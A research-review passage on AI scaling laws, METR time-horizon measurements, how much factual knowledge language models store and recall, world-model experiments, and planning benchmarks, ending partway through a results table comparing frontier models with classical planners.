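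The constants also affect how developers should divide a computing budget between parameters and training tokens. For Chinchilla's budget, the 2022 constants imply about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, unlike the model DeepMind built. The 2024 constants imply about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the real model and to the results of DeepMind's other two estimation methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various perturbations and confirmed its practical advice on dividing a budget, although the published formula was unreliable for long-range forecasts.

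This fragility is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate them, and that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. Even a close fit can extrapolate poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. On one set, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The rival was hardly more accurate at that distance, but when both formulas were fitted to less of the data, its error there was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's.

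### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't show developers what a model could do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model that can't calculate may have nearly the same loss as one that almost always can. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 percent to 99 percent. Its average loss falls by ln(99)/1000, or about 0.005, which is an eighth of the gap between the two Chinchilla fits at Chinchilla's own size.

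Some abilities did seem to appear unpredictably as models grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

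Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets credit only if all five are right. As the model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 98 percent, its score on whole answers goes from 3 to 17, 59 and 90 percent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore seem like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities on a large collection of tests involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the right answer.

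All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but that score is often the one that matters, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer's result is useful because a forecaster who measures accuracy per digit can sometimes predict a jump, though the forecaster has to know beforehand which smaller skill to measure. Even then, this may not always work. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

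In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments to check how often performance on downstream tasks (the ones people care about, as opposed to predicting text) follows a clean trend as models grow. They found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. In the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the pattern completely. The larger models may still have improved at many of the less predictable tasks, but it would have been hard to predict by how much from the smaller models' scores alone.

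### How small errors compound

The arithmetic behind the five-digit example matters even more for long tasks. If a model must get all 100 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it finishes 0.99^100 of its attempts, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent.

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. At 99 percent per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate makes the achievable task about ten times longer again. Single-step accuracy can therefore appear to level off near 100 percent while the length of the tasks the model can complete grows exponentially.

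The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. An agent that tests its own code can recover from mistakes, so it does better than the calculation suggests, but one that lacks a necessary skill does worse because it fails at the same point on every attempt.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The Chinchilla formula covers only training on text. Since 2024, developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

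In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the returns to longer reasoning and to more reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on AIME, a high school mathematics competition, from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33 percent to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart covering the models o1 and o3 roughly confirmed this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent for a 10,000-fold increase.

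Ord then compared these returns with those from training on text. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was trained with about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. By Ord's rough estimate, an equal gain would require about 1,000 times the test-time compute or a million times the reinforcement learning compute. The figure for reinforcement learning is so high partly because it gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much to learn from, per unit of computing power, as predicting text does.

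Increasing reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because developers had started with so little of it. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of training, ten times as much adds only 10 percent. But once it costs as much as the training on text, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that developers might get one more cheap increase and would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they must pay for every time someone uses the model.

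The estimate rests on a few charts from which OpenAI had removed the amounts of computing power, and mostly on one mathematics competition. It also treats the training recipe as fixed, and in the same month Devvrit Khatri and colleagues showed that the recipe matters a great deal. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning experiments, and found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

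R = R₀ + (Rₘ − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^k)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after training with computing power C. R₀ is its starting score, Rₘ is the ceiling it approaches, Cₘ is the computing power at which it has made half the possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent and k = 1, it reaches 40 percent at Cₘ, about 56 percent with ten times as much computing power, and nearly 60 percent with a hundred times as much. Further training can then add less than half a percentage point.

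Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training recipe raised the level at which performance plateaus, while others only helped the model approach that level sooner. A method that looked best in a small experiment could therefore lose in a large one. Using their best recipe, they fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the second half. This is good evidence that developers can forecast a run they have already started, but much weaker evidence about runs a thousand times as large. The test problems also resembled the training problems, so the curve doesn't measure whether the skill transfers to other kinds of problems.

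Before Ord wrote, Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought these increases might enable models to do eight-hour software tasks by August 2025, but they didn't. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week. This shows that poor returns to one input needn't slow the whole field within a year, but it doesn't refute Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning achieves alone, because the progress also came from longer reasoning, more training on text and better algorithms.

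### METR's time horizon

Those figures for task length come from METR, whose time horizon is now the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that is equivalent to

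p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length at which p is one half.

If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, because measuring that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

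The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all, where retrying wouldn't have helped.

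*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours by the end of that year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in its November 2026 update that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

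The rate of growth depends on the period measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. Faisal reports that the November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from a horizon of a week to one of a year takes between five and six doublings. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years at 196 days.

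### The Wharton curve

The Wharton team published its case for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). The team fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid missed the data by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

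The comparison favors the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two, but that error counts less than a 10 percent error on a model with a horizon of two and a half hours. Their sigmoid is therefore fitted mostly to the newest models. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two curves weren't directly comparable.

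They also proposed a second model to explain why growth might slow. In it, a system's ability is its base ability, which comes from training on text, multiplied by its reasoning ability, and each follows its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last, and then flattens after the final one passes its inflection point. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

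The first curve failed almost immediately. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

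The second model allowed growth to continue for longer, but METR's November results, five months after the model's last inflection point, showed no slowdown. Ge and colleagues had said, however, that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which ranks their paper first among failed predictions of a slowdown, leaves this out. METR had also warned about this kind of fit, because tiny differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

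Other forecasts were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

The product model is still useful for judging scaling claims. METR plots time horizons against release dates, and models released over that period differ in their methods as well as their size. If new ideas such as reasoning kept the curve going, anyone who extends it is assuming that more such ideas will arrive on time. In that case, the curve is better evidence for a forecast about the whole field than for the strong scaling claim.

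### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

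An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error: METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people. If so, those people would have finished faster than an average professional, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

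Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of human completion time represent equal progress in AI. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent growth around the time of GPT-4 and its immediate successors may have been easy to achieve. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

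The longest horizons are the least reliable because few of the tasks are still too hard for the models. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Small choices in the analysis also affect the longest horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

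### From test tasks to ordinary work

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks differ from most work. METR says that they are cleaner than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The people who set the times also didn't know the projects, so a "two-hour" task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced employee might need much less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

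Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work at 80 percent success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam derived those extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They are not METR's own measurements. The 80 percent standard may also exaggerate the gap, because employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent success at any task length. Naam discusses both objections, but some gap clearly exists. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows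 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If models improve at real work as fast as they do on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or about 18 months' delay at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports that it roughly tripled between June and November. If the gap keeps growing, the METR chart gives little indication of when models will do ordinary work. A few months of data from two companies can't establish a long-term trend, but these records measure ordinary work far more directly than test tasks do.

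The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's ratings of models at designing tests had still risen, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

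## Experiments on what models know

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it in a form that doesn't help with the question. Trends in test scores don't show which is the case, but researchers can find out by controlling the model's training data and then checking what it learned.

### How many facts fit in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up people to measure how much models store. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote a short biography from these facts. A model can't guess random values, so it has to store them, and the number of bits needed is easy to calculate. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and a university picked from 300 takes about 8. The five facts together take about 47 bits, plus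 a few more for the name.

After long training, models of many sizes and designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about roughly four million people. One with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain.

The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored half as much. When the training data contained seven times as much junk text as useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

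The 2-bit figure depends on the setup. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter by training on random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of small transformers. But in every case, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that holds for large models, a trillion parameters could store over 50 times as much as Wikipedia and the textbooks contain, even at the lowest rate. Large models are therefore unlikely to miss ordinary facts for lack of room. How often the training text repeats a fact matters more.

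### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in real training text support a fact. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000.

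People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to some questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents had caused the correct answers.

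For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and calculated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. The paper's introduction gives 10^15, so the estimate is very rough, but either number is far beyond any known model. Retrieval worked much better than scaling. Small models given the right Wikipedia paragraph were no longer worse on rare facts than on common ones, and even an ordinary keyword search helped a great deal.

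Larger models still hold more facts in their weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions, ranging from famous facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Models released in 2026 did no better than models of the same size from 2023. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires more reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month. Better training has evidently made small models better at reasoning without giving them more facts. This makes sense, because a model can't deduce facts like a museum's opening year from general principles.

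GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of Li's questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5 percent. On the most obscure questions, the best models got only 22 to 28 percent right, partly by guessing. Li's method gives no credit for "I don't know", so it underrates cautious models. Claude Opus's score fell from 71 percent in version 4.5 to 62 percent in version 4.8, probably because the later version declined to answer more often. Li also discarded questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, so some of the measured dependence on size comes from how the questions were selected.

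### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that large models often fail to produce facts they have stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it. They then asked about the fact without that text, in different wordings and in both directions.

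GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first. With reasoning, they still missed 11 or 12 percent. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages, nearly as many as from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63 percent of those stored facts, compared with 85 percent for the most visited pages.

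Scale mostly helped with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled from 85 to 23 percent, while the share that were stored but couldn't be recalled grew. Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scale than on helping models use what they have stored. That is reasonable for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor in training, but it may not hold for the most obscure facts that Li tested. Reasoning helped most with moderately obscure facts but didn't help with the most obscure ones, presumably because the models had never stored them.

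A model that can't recall a fact could say so, but many guess. On the *AA-Omniscience* (2025) test, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest, so about half of all its responses were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right but declined to answer far more often, and about 22 percent of its responses were wrong. A model that knows more facts therefore isn't necessarily more reliable about the ones it lacks. The difference also fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues that models trained only on text must make errors, which doesn't rule out teaching them to abstain in later training.

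Retrieval doesn't eliminate invented answers either. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models received a collection of documents and then questions about things that didn't exist. GLM-4.5 invented nothing when the collection was about 32,000 tokens long. Most models invented more answers when the collection was longer. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, made up answers to 96 percent of the questions at 128,000 tokens.

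### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

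After GPT-3 had learned facts stated with the name first, it was tested with the name last, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Versions from 350 million to 175 billion parameters all failed, and more training examples didn't help. GPT-4 seemed to have the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

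The same models have no trouble reversing a statement that is in the text they are reading. The problem is therefore in how training stores facts, not in how the models reason about them. A standard language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so training on "A is B" teaches it to produce B after A but not A after B.

This explanation suggests changing the training, and several groups have done so successfully. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, answered about 80 percent of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversals. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025),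 in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had models draw inferences from documents in their prompts, then added those inferences to the training data.

These remedies may not give a model a single representation of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts and found signs that they stored the two directions as separate entries. Reversal also worked only if training had made the model predict both names.

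Recalling facts in reverse is a small practical problem for current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse, and that reasoning reduced the gap to two points. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. But the training text probably states many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had seen in only one order, which is what Berglund and colleagues tested.

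### A coherent picture or a patchwork?

Even a model that gets every fact about a subject right may not have a consistent picture of it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97 percent of the time, and nearly all its turns were legal.

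If the model had a consistent map, it would allow the same onward routes from a corner however the taxi had reached it. On a test of this, the model scored 0.10, where a true map scores 1. Forcing a random detour at 1 percent of turns cut the share of valid trips from 99 to 69 percent, and forcing detours at 10 percent of turns cut it to 8 percent.

A model 17 times as large, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did no better. Another model of that size, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 0.50 on the map test and completed 97 percent of trips when half the turns were detours. Its training data included about three times as many trips, but their variety probably mattered too. The map the researchers reconstructed from its directions still contained physically impossible streets.

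Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

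*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the model's design. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up, their transformers learned Kepler's ellipses. When they also restricted the model to the last few positions, it learned something close to Newton's forces.

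Making the network wider had barely helped it learn a map of space, and adding data helped less as the dataset grew. The failure therefore supports the moderate scaling claim better than the strong one, provided these design changes count as routine. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they wanted. Limiting the model to recent positions gives it a hint about that law's form, and a scientist looking for an unknown law might not know which hint to give.

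In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) question whether better performance means better representation. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved through an open-ended search in an experiment called Picbreeder, and the other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the picture. The evolved network had neat, reusable parts, but the trained one had what they call a "fractured entangled representation", in which a single concept is split into several disconnected pieces and mixed up with unrelated concepts. They compare it to badly organized software, with the same logic copied into many files.

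They suspect that large models have this problem too, and that it hurts them most where training data is sparse, at the edges of human knowledge. That would be a serious objection to the strong scaling claim, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence about a language model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea: transformers trained to predict sequences produced by several independent processes represented each process separately, even when they had plenty of room to combine them. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) builds on the hypothesis by adding a training objective meant to make representations tidier. Neither paper settles how fractured the representations in frontier models are.

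### From small experiments to frontier models

A small experiment can prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good representation, because one counterexample is enough. The orbit model is one, and it weakens the argument that a falling loss must reflect deeper understanding. Small experiments also make causes easier to find, since researchers can change only the data or the design.

These experiments are poor at predicting how often a frontier model will fail, so claims about frontier models need to be tested on those models. The orbit model was trained only on positions, which it could predict by fitting curves without learning about forces. A frontier model is trained on physics textbooks, and it would be hard to predict the next line of a worked problem without using Newton's law. The estimates of storage, which range from 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, show that numerical results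 also carry over poorly.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) describes one such test, which checked whether seven frontier models gave consistent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and the chance of a flight delay at 50 percent if it rains and 10 percent if it doesn't. It should then put the overall chance of a delay at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. Two models came within about two percentage points on average, while three were persistently inconsistent. Models that reasoned for longer were no more consistent. Current methods can evidently produce a model that passes this test, but not reliably.

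Consistency is also easy to fake. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid every contradiction by never giving a statement or its opposite more than a 50 percent chance. In its tests, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters contradicted itself less often than one with 1 billion, but mainly because it crossed that threshold less often. Overall accuracy was about the same. Both models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the result is mostly a reason to check accuracy along with consistency.

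### The case for explicit knowledge

A database of explicit facts avoids some of these problems by design. If it records that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, a program can find the fact from either name. The database needs to store the fact only once, and a person can check or correct the entry.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a proposal from a workshop, that AI needs a new general-purpose knowledge resource with the same broad aim as Cyc. They point out that language models have gaps in their knowledge, robots lack the world knowledge they need for planning, and detecting false claims still depends heavily on human experts. They suggest an open framework that would let developers use modules of knowledge in practical applications.

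*Head-to-Tail* (2023), a study of whether language models would replace databases of facts, found that GPT-4 correctly answered only 46 percent of questions about even the most popular subjects. Models have since improved, and they can retrieve many of the facts they still lack from ordinary text, without anyone translating it into logic. The argument for explicit knowledge is strongest where people need to verify each fact, or where a program has to combine many facts exactly.

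Language models could also reduce the labor of writing the entries, which was a large part of Cyc's cost. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote formal descriptions of games for a computer to run. Of 134 working descriptions, only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The rest differed mostly because the models had added things. When describing open-ended situations, most of the models left things out instead.

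Some of the mismatches may be equally reasonable ways to describe the same game. But a shared knowledge base needs its entries to fit together, so someone would still have to decide which version to keep. Cyc's staff were still checking each new axiom by hand in 2023, and if axioms became easier to write, people like them would have more to check.

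## Experiments on search and planning

A search method that works on small problems may fail on large ones, so the most direct test of a scaling claim is to make the same problem steadily bigger. Puzzles suit this test because researchers can add one disk or block at a time without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

### Training networks to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them. Each example listed a graph's one-way connections, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. Simple proofs have the same structure. A statement such as "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" is a one-way connection, and a proof is a chain of such connections.

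A program generated the training examples, so the team never ran out of data, but the results depended heavily on which examples they used. In a random graph, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough to find the right turn. A network trained on 883 million examples of this kind did badly on problems that needed five steps, though it had seen some in training. Another network, trained on the same number of examples but with short and long searches equally common and shortcuts removed, was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. When the training examples stopped at 12 steps, the network could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer.

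The team also worked out how the successful networks search. For each point, the network records which other points lie within reach. Each layer merges these records, which can double their range. Six layers are therefore enough in principle for a route of 64 steps, which is longer than any route through 41 points.

Yet the networks had more trouble learning the method as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks with different random starting weights for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger while keeping the graphs at 31 points had no consistent effect on how much training the task took. When the networks wrote out the search step by step, three layers were enough, but learning still got harder with larger graphs. Larger networks learned this version from fewer examples but used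 more computing power overall.

Merrill and Sabharwal had proved that an idealized transformer can solve this problem if it writes out enough steps. The experiments show that ordinary training may not find weights that solve it, even with unlimited data. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because many of these networks used only 16 numbers to represent each position in the text, while large models use thousands. Saparov and colleagues accept that search might emerge at much larger sizes.

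A later paper shows that adding harder training examples can make a network worse at search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points in a graph are connected if the graph's points are up to 3^L steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers and 81 for four. Training examples within that limit teach the network an exact method, but examples beyond it teach a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, ordinary transformers learned the exact method too. This doesn't explain the failures on larger graphs in the earlier experiments, because those networks had enough layers.

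### Planning problems, plain and disguised

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. In its best-known problem, Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. One disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it becomes "overcome". Another replaces the words with random strings. A program that searches using only the rules does equally well on all three versions, while a model that relies on familiar text about blocks does worse on the two disguised versions.

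GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of the plain Blocksworld problems and less than 5 percent of the disguised ones. In September 2024, Valmeekam's group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which solved 98 percent of the plain problems, 53 percent of those disguised with misleading words and 37 percent of those disguised with random strings. But PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small. None has more than five blocks or needs more than 16 steps. When the group gave o1-preview plain problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 24 percent.

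Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight areas from a planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models worked without tools, and a program checked their plans. For comparison, they gave three classical planners, programs built to search for plans, 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. A later version of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

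| | Tasks solved, ordinary words | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

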